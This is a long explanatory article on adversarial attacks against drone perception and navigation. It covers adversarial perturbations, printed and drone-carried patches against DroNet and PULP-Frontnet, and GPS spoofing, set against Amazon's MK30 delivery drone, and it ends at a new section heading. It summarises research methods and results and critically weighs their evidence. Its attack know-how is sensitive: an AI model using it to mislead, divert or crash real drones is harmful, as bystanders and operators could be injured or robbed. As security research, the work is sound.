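# Visual attacks on delivery drones: how image perturbations and false positions mislead perception and change routes

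## How a delivery drone sees, locates itself and chooses its path

Delivery drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry small parcels from a depot to a customer, usually without a pilot steering them. Throughout the flight, the onboard computer needs the aircraft's position and the location of anything it might hit. Satellite navigation (GPS) provides most of the positioning. Cameras provide much of the obstacle information, and neural networks recognise people, animals and other aircraft in the images. Software called a planner takes this position and obstacle information as given and computes a path to the destination.

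Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, deliberately computed change to an image can make a neural network misidentify its contents. Later work moved from image files to printed patterns, projected light and altered landing markers, and some of it targeted drones. GPS spoofing affects the route planner without altering images. The attacker sends counterfeit satellite-navigation signals so that the drone's receiver computes a false position or time. Most of the published experiments used research aircraft, consumer drones or recorded images, and there seems to be no public record of such an attack on a working delivery service. How well these results apply to commercial delivery drones depends on how those drones work, which outsiders know only in part.

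Amazon's MK30 is a convenient example because US and British regulators have published documents about it, and it is also widely used. In *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, an article on Amazon's own news site, Greenawalt (2026) reports 11 US launch sites in August 2026, each serving about 175 square miles, and thousands of deliveries a day.

### One delivery, from launch to return

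The customer first picks a drop point, often in the back yard, as an Amazon manager explained to Stephens in *An up-close, inside look at Amazon's new delivery drones flying in KCK*. When Amazon asked to fly the MK30 drone from Tolleson, Arizona, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prepared the *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024). According to this assessment, Amazon vets each site beforehand, and the drone follows a predefined route to it. It also describes the aircraft, which weighs about 78 lb and carries up to 5 lb. Six propellers lift the drone vertically, then its wings carry it forward at up to 73 mph. It stays below 400 ft and within 7.5 miles of its depot.

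ESA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a report by the consultancy Environmental Science Associates, divides the trip into timed phases:

| Phase | Height above ground | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical take-off | 0 to 115 ft | 15 s |
| Transition to forward flight, climb | 115 ft to cruise height | 40 s |
| Outbound cruise, 58.3 knots (67 mph) | 180 to 279 ft, typically 200 ft | varies with distance |
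| Descent and braking | 200 to 140 ft | 30 s |
| Vertical descent over the drop point | 140 to 13 ft | 27 s |
| Package release | 13 ft | 4 s |
| Vertical climb | 13 to 197 ft | 30 s |
| Transition to forward flight, climb | 197 ft to cruise height | 40 s |
| Return cruise, 58.3 knots | 279 to 377 ft, typically 345 ft | varies with distance |
| Descent and braking | cruise height to 197 ft | 30 s |
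| Vertical landing at the depot | 197 to 0 ft | 35 s |

During the cruise, the drone's main task is to stay on its route, and the main moving hazard is other aircraft. A presentation in the files of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) describes an onboard optical "Detect-and-Avoid" system, ADS-B, by which aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and a human flight monitor who may intervene at any point. Another CAA document places the optical system last among three layers of protection, after a study of the local airspace and the monitoring of other aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts. If the cameras gave a wrong output, the drone would therefore still have other protection against colliding with a helicopter, provided that the helicopter broadcasts its position.

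The drone relies more heavily on its cameras during descent. Satellite maps do not show recent additions such as a new trampoline, and Amazon tells British customers that the cameras that watch for aircraft in flight also detect such obstacles on the way down. According to ESA, Amazon's safety guidance requires 5 metres of clearance around the drop point, and the drone aborts the delivery if it detects a person, animal or object inside that circle. The manager Stephens interviewed said that if a dog in the yard stays in the way, the drone keeps the package and flies home. After a normal drop from about 13 ft, the drone climbs vertically and returns along its predefined route, flying higher than on the way out.

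A flight can also end in a contingency landing, an unplanned landing that the drone starts itself when it cannot safely continue. The MK30 switches to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic or multiple system failures can trigger such a landing. Nobody has vetted the landing spot in advance, so the drone relies more on perception than it does at a customer's address.

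### What Amazon has published about the cameras, and what it has not

Amazon describes the MK30's perception system as machine learning "trained to accurately identify objects like humans, animals, obstacles, and other aircraft". A separate computer monitors the primary flight-control algorithm, and if it finds an anomaly, it can hand control to a backup and send the drone home. This protects against flight-control faults, but the description does not make clear whether it would also catch a confident but wrong output from a camera network.

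Amazon disclosed more in 2019 about an earlier drone. It said the aircraft found static objects such as chimneys with multi-view stereo vision, which measures distance by comparing images from different viewpoints. During descent, the drone ran stereo vision in parallel with algorithms trained to detect people and animals from above. It used separate computer-vision techniques to detect wires, which Amazon ranked among the hardest problems in low flight. The parallel arrangement matters for security because stereo vision measures the shape of a scene without needing to recognise anything in it. Still, the 2019 design is weak evidence about an aircraft that Amazon later developed from scratch.

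Amazon's MK30 drone also uses sensors other than cameras. DroneXL (2025), a trade news site, linked its altitude sensing to lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. The site also reported that Amazon says it now uses several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident. The MK30 has had accidents, but none is known to have involved an attacker. Amazon's job advertisement *Senior Systems Engineer* lists radar processing alongside computer vision, but this does not establish that the MK30 carries radar.

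These documents omit most of what an engineer would need to predict the effect of an attack. They do not specify the neural network, its training data, the confidence level at which a detection is treated as an obstacle, or the rule for choosing between two sensors that disagree. For these details, one has to use published research systems as stand-ins.

### How a network turns pixels into boxes and scores

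A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. A convolutional neural network (CNN) recognises image content by applying small learned filters across this grid in successive layers. A three-by-three filter might have −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. At each position, the network multiplies the nine filter values by the nine pixels beneath them and adds the results. The sum is zero over an evenly grey lawn. Over the edge of a shed, where the pixels on the left are 0.2 and those on the right are 0.8, it is 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the filter responds to vertical edges. The next layer applies its own filters to the responses of many such filters to detect corners and textures, and later layers respond to arrangements that resemble a head or a wheel. Training adjusts the filters over a large set of labelled images until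 the network's outputs match the labels.

An object detector outputs a box, a class label and a confidence score for each object it finds in an image. A typical detector evaluates thousands of candidate locations, and for each one it produces four numbers that define a box and a score for each class it was trained to detect. The software then discards all candidates below a threshold, for example 0.5, and where several boxes overlap on the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score. With that threshold, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 removes a person from the output. An attacker can therefore hide someone by pushing their score below the threshold, without making the detector mistake them for something else.

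A detector can also fail without an attack, because nobody trained it on the object in view. Ghazanfari and Wei (2026), in *See&Say*, measured this failure in the task of checking a drop zone. They recorded three scenes in front and back yards in Fairfax, Virginia, and had a person mark the unsafe areas in 120 frames. Two common detectors, trained on ten categories of object in aerial images and combined with a program that traces outlines, found only about 8% of the unsafe area, although at least 95% of what they flagged was unsafe. Adding a test for flat ground raised the share found to about 63%.

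Their own system uses a single colour camera. One network estimates depth, and the software marks ground as unsafe where the depth changes sharply. A second network outlines hazards named in a list, which a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) revises to suit the scene. The final map marks a pixel unsafe if either the depth test or the hazard detector flags it. The vision-language model also uses five frames together to decide whether the intended drop pad is safe. It was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the hazard detector with the ten standard categories. The sample is small and the scenes come from one suburb, so these results are weak evidence of how the system would perform in other yards.

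Under the map's either-or rule, an attacker can create a false hazard by misleading just one of the two branches. Hiding a real hazard requires misleading both, since a box that the hazard detector misses may still appear as a bump in the depth estimate. If the rule required both branches to agree, hiding a hazard would be the easier attack. Amazon has not disclosed which rule the MK30 follows.

### Estimating position, distance and motion

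A GPS receiver calculates its distance from several satellites by measuring how long their signals take to arrive. With four or more satellites, it can solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. This gives an absolute position that does not become less accurate as the flight goes on. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*, write that most small drones use GPS as their only navigation source for following waypoints and returning home, and that civilian GPS signals are not encrypted. Their survey defines small drones as those under 55 lb, which excludes Amazon's MK30. Amazon also claims that the MK30 has a "redundant navigation and control system", so the survey's statement about reliance on GPS should not be assumed to apply to it.

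Inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) measure acceleration and rotation many times a second and need no outside signal. The computer adds up acceleration to get speed, and speed to get position, so small errors add up too. Inertial sensors therefore work very well for covering short gaps in other position data, but poorly for navigating across a city. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared shifts the position estimate by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

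Stereo depth relies on the fact that a near object shifts more between two viewpoints than a distant one. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the cameras and *d* the shift in pixels, the distance to the object is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

For a stereo pair with an illustrative focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object 30 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. If the matching software is wrong by up to one pixel, the estimated distance can be anywhere from about 27 to 33 metres. At 60 metres the shift is only 5 pixels, and the same error gives an estimate anywhere from 50 to 75 metres. The software also has to find the same point in both images, which is difficult on blank surfaces and thin wires.

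Visual odometry estimates a vehicle's own motion from the change between successive camera images. If the ground shifts 50 pixels toward the rear of the image and the drone's height is known, the software can calculate how far the drone has moved forward. This requires no satellites, but because it measures only movement since the last image, its errors accumulate, as they do with the inertial sensors. An error of 1% of the distance flown would amount to 120 metres at the edge of the MK30's service area. To correct this drift, the drone needs an absolute position reference, such as GPS or a match between the camera image and a stored map.

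A navigation filter combines these sources and gives more weight to those with smaller expected errors. Suppose GPS puts the drone 100 metres along its route with a typical error of 2 metres, while the inertial and visual estimates together put it at 104 metres with a typical error of 4 metres. Weighting each by the inverse square of its error gives GPS a weight of 80% and a combined position of 100.8 metres. This method works well when the stated errors are accurate. However, a counterfeit GPS signal that reports the same 2-metre error will also get a weight of 80%, unless the filter checks whether the sources contradict each other.

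### The adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or scene, computed to make a network give a wrong output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues made image classifiers fail by altering photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference.

The definition borrows the machinery of training. Let *x* be the image, *y* the correct answer and *f* the network with its learned parameters *θ*. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct answer. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts *θ* to make the loss small. The attack keeps *θ* fixed and looks for a change *δ* to the image that makes the loss large:

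$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The condition on the right prevents any pixel from changing by more than *ε*, which keeps the alteration faint. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, *δ* instead minimises the loss measured against that answer.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard explanation of why invisible changes to an image can have such a large effect, and a simple linear detector can illustrate it. In this example, an image of 100 by 100 pixels is represented by 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1. The detector multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total *s*, and converts *s* into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−s) that a person is present. Each weight is either +0.04 or −0.04, and the original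 image has a total of 2, which gives a confidence of 88%.

Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, darkening pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, but all 10,000 changes together lower it by 4, from 2 to −2. The confidence drops from 88% to 12%, below the 50% threshold, so the detector no longer reports a person.

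Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the changes mostly cancel out. The typical shift in the total is 0.0004 multiplied by the square root of 10,000, or 0.04, which keeps the confidence within about a percentage point of 88%. A detector can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail against a computed pattern that looks no worse. The shift from a computed pattern also grows with image size. At the same average weight, four times as many pixels produce four times the shift.

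Real networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over small changes. Attack methods exploit this by computing which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, taking a small step in that direction and repeating. A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes the attacker can edit the pixel values between the camera and the network, which a person standing in a garden cannot do.

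### Patches that survive in the world

An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one visible area, which someone can print and place in the scene. Brown and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) with a printed sticker that made a classifier report a toaster when it lay beside other objects. The perturbation is limited in area rather than strength, so its colours can be as strong as the printer allows.

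A printed pattern has to work from positions that the attacker does not choose. A drone passes overhead at some angle, the sun moves, and the printer reproduces some colours badly. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), whose best-known exhibit is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from many viewpoints. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average result over a whole range of viewing conditions. For a patch *p* it reads

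$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(A(p,x,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *A* applies a transformation *t* to the patch and then pastes it into scene *x*. Each *t* is one combination of angle, distance, lighting and printing error, and 𝔼 is the average over many scenes and combinations.

Suppose a detector reports a person only when the score is at least 0.5. One pattern cuts the person's score from 0.9 to 0.05 at one angle but leaves it at 0.85 at four others, so the score averages 0.69 and the person is hidden at only one angle in five. A second pattern cuts the score to 0.4 at all five angles, which hides the person at every one. Expectation over transformation favours the second pattern because it averages over the angles, and that pattern is also more useful against a moving camera.

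Averaging has limits, and the most obvious is distance. Through the illustrative camera above, a patch one metre wide spans about 16 pixels from the MK30's typical outbound height of 200 ft and 250 pixels from its drop height of 13 ft. Sixteen pixels leave little room for a detailed pattern, so results from a low-flying research drone apply more naturally to the descent than to the cruise. The average also covers only the conditions the attacker included, so a patch that worked well in the laboratory may fail when there is rain or motion blur.

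### What the attacker knows about the network

Solving either formula directly requires the parameters *θ*. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack, and one made without them is called a black-box attack. A black-box attacker can send many images to the target network and learn from its outputs, or compute a perturbation on a different network and hope that it also works on the target. When a perturbation computed on one network works on another, this is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed it in 2013. It happens because networks that learn the same task from similar images tend to rely on similar features.

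The MK30 is a black box to outsiders, and its detection scores never leave the aircraft, so an attacker has to develop the attack on a publicly available detector and rely on it transferring to the drone. This secrecy makes an attack harder and its success uncertain, but it is not a defence in itself, because transfer sometimes works. When a paper reports a high success rate, it is therefore important to check whether the researchers had the target model's parameters.

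### Three errors that reach the planner

Any attack changes the flight only through the information the planner receives. A **false obstacle** is an object that appears in the planner's data but does not exist. The planner responds as it should to a real one, by going around it, holding back or abandoning the drop. The immediate result is usually a lost delivery, though the detour may bring the drone closer to a real obstacle.

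A **missed obstacle** is a real object that appears as free space in the data. This is dangerous because the planner carries on as normal, continuing the drop with a person inside the 5-metre circle or the climb towards a wire.

A **false position** is an error in the drone's estimate of its own location. If the navigation system reports a point 20 metres east of the true one, the controller will steer 20 metres west to correct, putting the drone off its route while the system shows it exactly on course. The same error shifts the positions of obstacles from a stored map relative to the drone. Working cameras can still prevent a collision on the wrong course, because they measure each obstacle's distance directly from the drone.

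One bad image is seldom enough to change a drone's path. If the software processes ten frames a second, a drone at cruising speed travels about 3 metres between frames, and the next frame may restore the correct output. The strongest evidence that an attack can change the path comes from a closed-loop test, in which the network's wrong output moves the drone and so changes the next image it sees. A test on recorded images can show that a detector fails, but not whether the failure would last long enough to alter the path.

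GPS spoofing produces a false position by deceiving a radio receiver, so even a perfect object detector would not protect a drone from it. Some attacks on the camera can have the same effect if the drone uses the camera to check or replace GPS. With visual odometry, which estimates motion from camera images, a drone can detect a counterfeit signal if the movement of the ground below does not match the change in its reported position. But a pattern or projected light that disrupts this motion estimate can also produce a false position, without any radio transmitter. Amazon does not say in its public descriptions of the MK30 whether the drone uses its cameras this way.

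## Pixel noise and flying patches against networks that steer a drone

In some research drones, a neural network converts camera images directly into speed and direction commands, with no planner in between, so a wrong output can turn the aircraft within a fraction of a second. Researchers have attacked two such networks in detail: DroNet, which flies a drone along streets, and PULP-Frontnet, which keeps a very small drone in front of a person. The attacks on DroNet changed pixel values in the image, and those on PULP-Frontnet used printed patterns that a second drone carried into view.

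### How DroNet turns an image into a flight command

Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) trained *DroNet*, a small CNN, on footage from ground vehicles because flying a drone close to collisions in a city would have been dangerous. The steering examples came from a public dataset of car-driving images. For the collision examples, they rode a bicycle towards cars, pedestrians and plants with a camera on the handlebars, and labelled about 32,000 images by hand as close to a collision or far from one.

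The network takes one greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and outputs a steering value *s* between −1 and 1 and a collision probability *p* between 0 and 1. Two formulas turn these numbers into commands:

$$v_k=(1-\alpha)\,v_{k-1}+\alpha\,(1-p_k)\,V_{\max}\qquad \psi_k=(1-\beta)\,\psi_{k-1}+\beta\,\tfrac{\pi}{2}\,s_k$$

Here *v* is the commanded forward speed, *ψ* is the commanded turn and *k* is the image number. Loquercio and colleagues set *α* to 0.7 and *β* to 0.5, so each new command keeps 30% of the previous speed and half of the previous turn. This smooths the flight and limits the effect of one bad image.

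If a single image produces a false collision probability of 1 while the drone is flying at full speed down a clear street, the speed command drops to 30% of the maximum, then recovers to 79% and 94% over the next two images. At the network's 20 frames a second, the drone loses only the distance it would have flown in a twentieth of a second. If the false output lasts for three frames, the command falls below 3% and the drone practically stops. A false steering value of 0.5 turns the commanded heading by 22.5 degrees after one frame and 39 degrees after three. An attacker therefore needs several wrong frames in a row, but a fifth of a second is long enough for them.

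### Two ways to change the pixels

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) presented two white-box attacks on networks that steer a drone. They believed theirs was the first study of adversarial attacks on drones that rely on deep learning. Marcello (2025) describes the algorithms and the results on DroNet in lecture slides of the same title.

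The faster attack calculates how strongly each pixel influences the two outputs, then shifts the most influential pixels once, all by the same small amount. In one set of example images, the attack changed a quarter of the pixels by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about one brightness step in an ordinary image file. According to Marcello, barely visible changes could move the collision probability from 0 to 1.

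The slower attack looks for the smallest change to the image that moves the output by at least a chosen threshold *τ*:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|f_\theta(x')-f_\theta(x)\|_2\ge\tau$$

Marcello gives these results for it:

| Required output change *τ* | Average output change | Average image change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 10.9% | 99.9% |
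| 0.5 | 0.52 | 16.3% | 98.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 18.6% | 93.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 24.9% | 89.2% |

The output change combines the changes in steering and collision probability into one length, √(Δ*s*² + Δ*p*²). A change of 0.5 could be entirely in steering, which would turn the commanded heading by 45 degrees once the smoothing had caught up, or entirely in collision probability, which would halve the speed of a drone on a clear street. It could also be 0.3 in one output and 0.4 in the other.

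The perfect score in the top row is for a steering change of only 0.1, which is about the size of DroNet's typical error on test images without any attack (0.109). The rows from 0.5 down matter more for safety, and the attack still succeeded there in at least about nine cases out of ten.

Tian and colleagues call their altered images imperceptible, which seems doubtful for the larger changes. At a typical image brightness of 0.5, a 16.3% change comes to about 21 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel. A person comparing the original and altered images would probably notice the grain. Nobody compares them during an autonomous flight, though, so visibility matters mainly if software checks the images.

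Two defences helped somewhat. Retraining DroNet on attacked images lowered the slower attack's success rate from 98.5% to 92.2% at a threshold of 0.5, but increased training time from about 4 hours to more than 16. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first with smoother responses, did better at its best setting, cutting the success rate from 99.9% to 61.2% at a threshold of 0.25. Other settings gave much weaker protection. An attack that still works on about three images in five could easily produce the short run of wrong frames needed to overcome DroNet's smoothing.

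All these results come from DroNet's public image collections, so no drone moved in response to the wrong commands.

### What "untargeted" means for a steering network

An untargeted attack pushes a network's output away from its original or correct value, whereas a targeted attack pushes it toward a particular wrong value, such as a sharp left turn. Untargeted attacks on steering came first. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) used them against networks that predict a car's steering angle, pushing the prediction further from the true angle.

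Tian and colleagues call their slower attack targeted because the attacker sets the threshold in advance. But the threshold sets only how far the output moves, not in which direction. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) therefore class both attacks as untargeted, and add that such an attack might even improve the network's performance. Suppose the correct steering value on a bend is 0.4 and DroNet outputs 0.1. An attack that moves the output by 0.3 counts as a success whether the result is 0.4, the correct value, or −0.2, which steers the drone off the road.

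An attack's effect on the collision probability is more predictable, because the probability must stay between 0 and 1. On an empty street it is already near 0, so a large change can only raise it and slow the drone. In front of a pedestrian it is near 1, so a large change can only lower it and let the drone speed up. The slower attack makes whichever change requires altering the image least, which may be either of these or just a turn.

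The faster attack is more biased towards false alarms and turns to one side because, as Marcello describes the rule, it moves each selected pixel in the direction that raises the sum of the two outputs. The rule is not designed to lower the collision probability, so the attack would hide a real pedestrian only by chance. For a drone in a street, this makes the faster attack more disruptive than dangerous, although an unexpected turn near a wall could still cause a crash.

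### Why a bystander cannot change the pixels

Both attacks compute a separate alteration for each image, and the alteration must line up with that image pixel by pixel. The attacker therefore needs access to the images between the camera and the network.

In DroNet's original test set-up, a consumer drone, the Parrot Bebop 2, sent its images over Wi-Fi to a separate computer that ran the network. In Marcello's account, the attacker injects the altered pixels over this Wi-Fi link. *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019) then adapted DroNet to a processor small enough for a miniature drone to carry. When the network runs on board, there is no video link to intercept, so the attacker has to get malicious software onto the aircraft.

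Both attacks were also too slow to alter every frame of a live flight. DroNet processes a new image every 0.05 seconds. On a workstation with four graphics processors, the faster attack took about 0.105 seconds per image and the slower one took 7.42 seconds, long enough for DroNet to process about 148 more images.

Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022), in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a network to produce each image alteration in a single pass. They targeted an object detector whose output guided a vehicle towards an object, and assumed that malware had access to the image stream. The malware made the detector place a false box in the image, and a learning program found by trial and error which boxes sent the vehicle off course.

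In one closed-loop simulation by Yoon and colleagues, a drone flew towards a car. It never crashed without an attack, but crashed in 74% to 76% of runs when a trained network altered every frame. A more selective version altered 55% of the frames and caused crashes in 52% of runs. Recomputing the alteration from scratch took about a second each time, which was too slow to cause any crashes. They also attacked a small real drone as it tracked a bottle in an office, and it crashed after ten minutes of training during flight. This is good evidence that altered pixels can crash a drone, but the attacker must already have access to its computer or video link.

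An attacker with that much access often has easier options. *ASGARD* (2026), a study of protecting drones that fly by learned control, deals with software exploits that alter the movement commands directly, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the camera. The best reason to alter images anyway is to avoid detection. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, changed camera images and sensor readings together in a simulator, so that the two stayed consistent and the drone's anomaly detector raised no alarm.

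### A printed patch with its own aircraft

An attacker can use a printed patch without access to the drone's computer, but a patch on a wall drops out of view once the drone has passed. Hanfeld and colleagues proposed mounting the patch on a second drone. The attacker could then keep it in front of the target's camera and choose where in the image it appears.

The attacked network, PULP-Frontnet, takes a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels and estimates a person's position and facing direction relative to the drone. The controller uses this estimate to choose the drone's next position and keep the person in the centre of the view. The tracking is imprecise even without an attack. In tests reported in *NanoCockpit* (2026), a miniature drone running PULP-Frontnet had to stay 1.5 metres in front of a walking person, and its average position error was between 0.80 and 1.01 metres, depending on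 the frame rate.

Hanfeld and colleagues wanted the network to output false positions of the attacker's choosing, which makes their attack targeted. They also assumed full knowledge of the network. The usual method for printed patches averages over viewing conditions that the attacker cannot control. Here the attacker controls the position and apparent size of the patch, so these become part of the solution:

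$$\min_{P,\,T_1,\dots,T_K}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{C\in S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar p_k-f_\theta\big(\mathrm{place}(C,P,T_k)\big)\big\|_2$$

*C* is a camera image from the collection *S*, and *P* is the patch. Each *T* is one placement, meaning a position and size in the image, and each *p̄* is the false position the attacker wants at that placement. The main experiment used two false positions, each 1 metre ahead of the drone and 1 metre to its left or right. The same patch had to produce the left position when it appeared at one place in the image and the right position when it appeared at another. The patch always stayed upright, because an ordinary drone cannot hover at a tilt.

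The researchers compared three ways to optimise the pattern and its placements. **Joint optimisation** adjusts both together in small steps. It is quick but can get stuck at a mediocre placement, where every small move makes the result worse. **Split optimisation** alternates between the two. It improves the pattern while the placements stay fixed, then tries 20 starting points for each placement, 19 of them random, and keeps the best. **Hybrid optimisation** starts with joint steps, then searches for better placements as split optimisation does.

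Hybrid optimisation had the lowest error on images held back for testing, 42% below joint optimisation and 4% below split optimisation. All three beat an older method that chose placements at random and optimised only the pattern. But repeated searches made the hybrid and split methods take about 30 times as long as the joint method, and Hanfeld and colleagues concluded that joint optimisation might be the better choice in practice.

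The patch worked well for up to four false positions and became less reliable with more, particularly when the false person was more than half a metre above or below the camera, where PULP-Frontnet's training images contained few people. It was also harder to place the false person on the side of the image where people seldom appeared in the data. The directions available to an attacker therefore depend partly on the images the drone's developer collected.

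The starting pattern also affected the error. Starting from a photograph of a face gave an average error of 0.024 in the best case, compared with 0.053 from random noise and 0.099 from a blank white square. But another face did no better than the noise, and the finished patterns did not look like people. Hanfeld and colleagues did all of this with recorded images, pasting the patch in by computer.

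### Several patches and a policy for using them

Later that year, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, extended the method to several patches and tested it in flight. Each patch can then be optimised for the false positions it produces best. The training encourages this by weighting each patch's error *L* in proportion to e^−*L*. If one patch misses a false position by 0.2 metres and another by 1.2 metres, the first gets 73% of the weight and the second 27%, so further training improves mainly the first patch for that position.

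Using three patches instead of one reduced the error considerably, but using five reduced it only slightly more. Three patches are few enough for a single attacking drone, which could carry up to four on the sides of a box and turn to show the one needed.

The researchers also tested whether patches computed on the full network would work on the simplified version that miniature drones run, which has its parameters rounded to whole numbers. Patches from joint optimisation worked almost as well, with an error of 0.052 compared with 0.046 for patches computed directly on the rounded network. Patches from split optimisation did much worse, with an error of 0.192 compared with 0.048. This is a very mild test of transfer, because both versions share the same design and training. The change in error from rounding alone suggests that an attacker who had to guess the network might do considerably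 worse.

The last component is the attack policy, which determines where the attacking drone should fly. It starts from the victim's current position and the point where the attacker wants the victim to go. For each combination of patch and false position, the software calculates where the controller would send the victim if the network output exactly that position. It selects the combination that would bring the victim closest to the desired point, then calculates where the attacking drone must be for the chosen patch to appear at the right place and size.

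The attack keeps working only if the attacking drone moves with the victim. Normally, a follower drone that turns towards a person on its left stops turning once the person is at the centre of the image. If the attacking drone moves too, the patch stays at the same place in the image, so the network keeps placing a person on the left and the victim keeps turning. To do this, the attacker must know the network's parameters, the controller's rule, the camera's optical properties, and the victim's position and orientation at every moment.

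### What happened in the flights

For the real flights, Hanfeld and colleagues used two patches and five false positions. The attacker's chosen path for the victim was a smooth curve that reached half a metre to either side, at constant height. They measured how far the victim was from this path on average:

| In the flight space | Mean distance from the chosen path | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
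| Victim and person, no attack | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Victim and attacking drone | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Victim, person and attacking drone | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The attack's apparently best result, from the flight with a person present, is misleading. The researchers explain that in the second half of that flight, the victim drone responded to the person again instead of the patch, and the person happened to be walking where the attacker wanted the drone to go. They describe the errors as high overall and attribute them to air resistance on the patch, which kept the attacking drone from flying fast.

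The path was also so narrow that a drone could stay close to it without following it. If the path was a sine wave, a drone hovering in place at its midpoint would have averaged about 0.32 metres from it, closer than in any of the three flights. None of the flights used an attacking drone with a blank or random board, so the figures do not separate the effect of the pattern from that of a large object in front of the camera.

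The laboratory flights support the claim that a patch on a second drone can distract a slow follower drone from a person, but not the paper's broader claim that the attacker can gain "full control" over the victim. The tests on recorded images are stronger evidence that the pattern itself has an effect, because the optimised patches did clearly better than random noise at the same placements.

Hanfeld's group does not seem to have published another flying-patch paper, but other researchers have studied related attacks and defences. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacks drones that track a target by camera and pulls them closer to it. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) attacks DroNet again, this time by planting hidden weaknesses in the network. *DPAD* (2025), a defence, reports cutting the errors that attacks cause in a drone's predictions by up to 80%,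 but it protects networks that forecast a trajectory from a series of measurements, not from camera images.

### When the drone follows waypoints

An untargeted attack is enough for someone who only wants to stop a drone or make it crash, because any large error can serve that aim. Someone who wants to steal the parcel needs a targeted attack, choosing the direction of the error and sustaining it until the drone reaches a particular place. Both attacks are easier against a drone without a destination, such as one steered by DroNet. Loquercio and colleagues note that DroNet cannot directly be given a goal, and that at intersections the drone usually flew off in a random direction. They did not intend the network to replace map-based navigation. The University of Zurich named parcel delivery as a possible use when it announced the work, but the researchers warned against exaggerated expectations.

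A false steering output that turns a drone by 10 degrees for five seconds at 5 metres per second moves it 4.3 metres to one side of its original line. DroNet keeps no record of that line, so it continues along whatever looks like a street ahead. A delivery drone that follows waypoints compares its position with the planned line to its destination, detects the error and steers back. To keep such a drone off its route, an attacker has to maintain the false output for as long as the diversion lasts, or falsify the position the drone uses for the comparison.

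The camera network in a drone of this kind usually has no steering output to attack. DroNet's collision probability has a closer equivalent, since a planner also needs obstacle information. Raising that probability corresponds to creating a false obstacle, and lowering it corresponds to causing a missed one. The drone's response depends on the planner's rules, which the attacker would also have to know to predict the path.

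This distinction is less clear in newer designs, because learned systems can also fly to a destination. The 2025 study *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* examined a drone whose learned controller combined a target position with obstacle avoidance. GPS spoofing with no limit on the false values turned the drone off its path and into a collision. Having a destination protects a drone against a brief steering error, but here it also gave the attacker another input to falsify.

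Planning ahead does not guarantee protection either if the planner works directly from images. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches against four systems that plan a car's path from camera images. On one recorded drive, the optimised patch succeeded against all four, while a random texture left the collision rates unchanged. The drone flights did not include this comparison with a random texture. Across all the recorded drives, the patch hardly affected one system, although direct changes to its input pixels degraded its performance badly. Recorded car drives differ greatly from delivery drone flights, but the result matters if delivery companies adopt planners of this type. This is a realistic possibility, since *ASGARD* describes learned control as a leading approach in robotics.

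Amazon's MK30 follows a predefined route rather than a person, so the flying-patch attack does not directly apply to it. Speed is also an obstacle, because the MK30 cruises at about 30 metres per second and Hanfeld's attacking drone struggled with the drag of its patch even at low indoor speeds. The MK30's vertical descent over the customer's yard, at an average of about 1.4 metres per second, would be slow enough, but a second drone hovering near the drop point should make the MK30 abandon the delivery even without a pattern.

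## Printed patches that hide objects from detectors looking down

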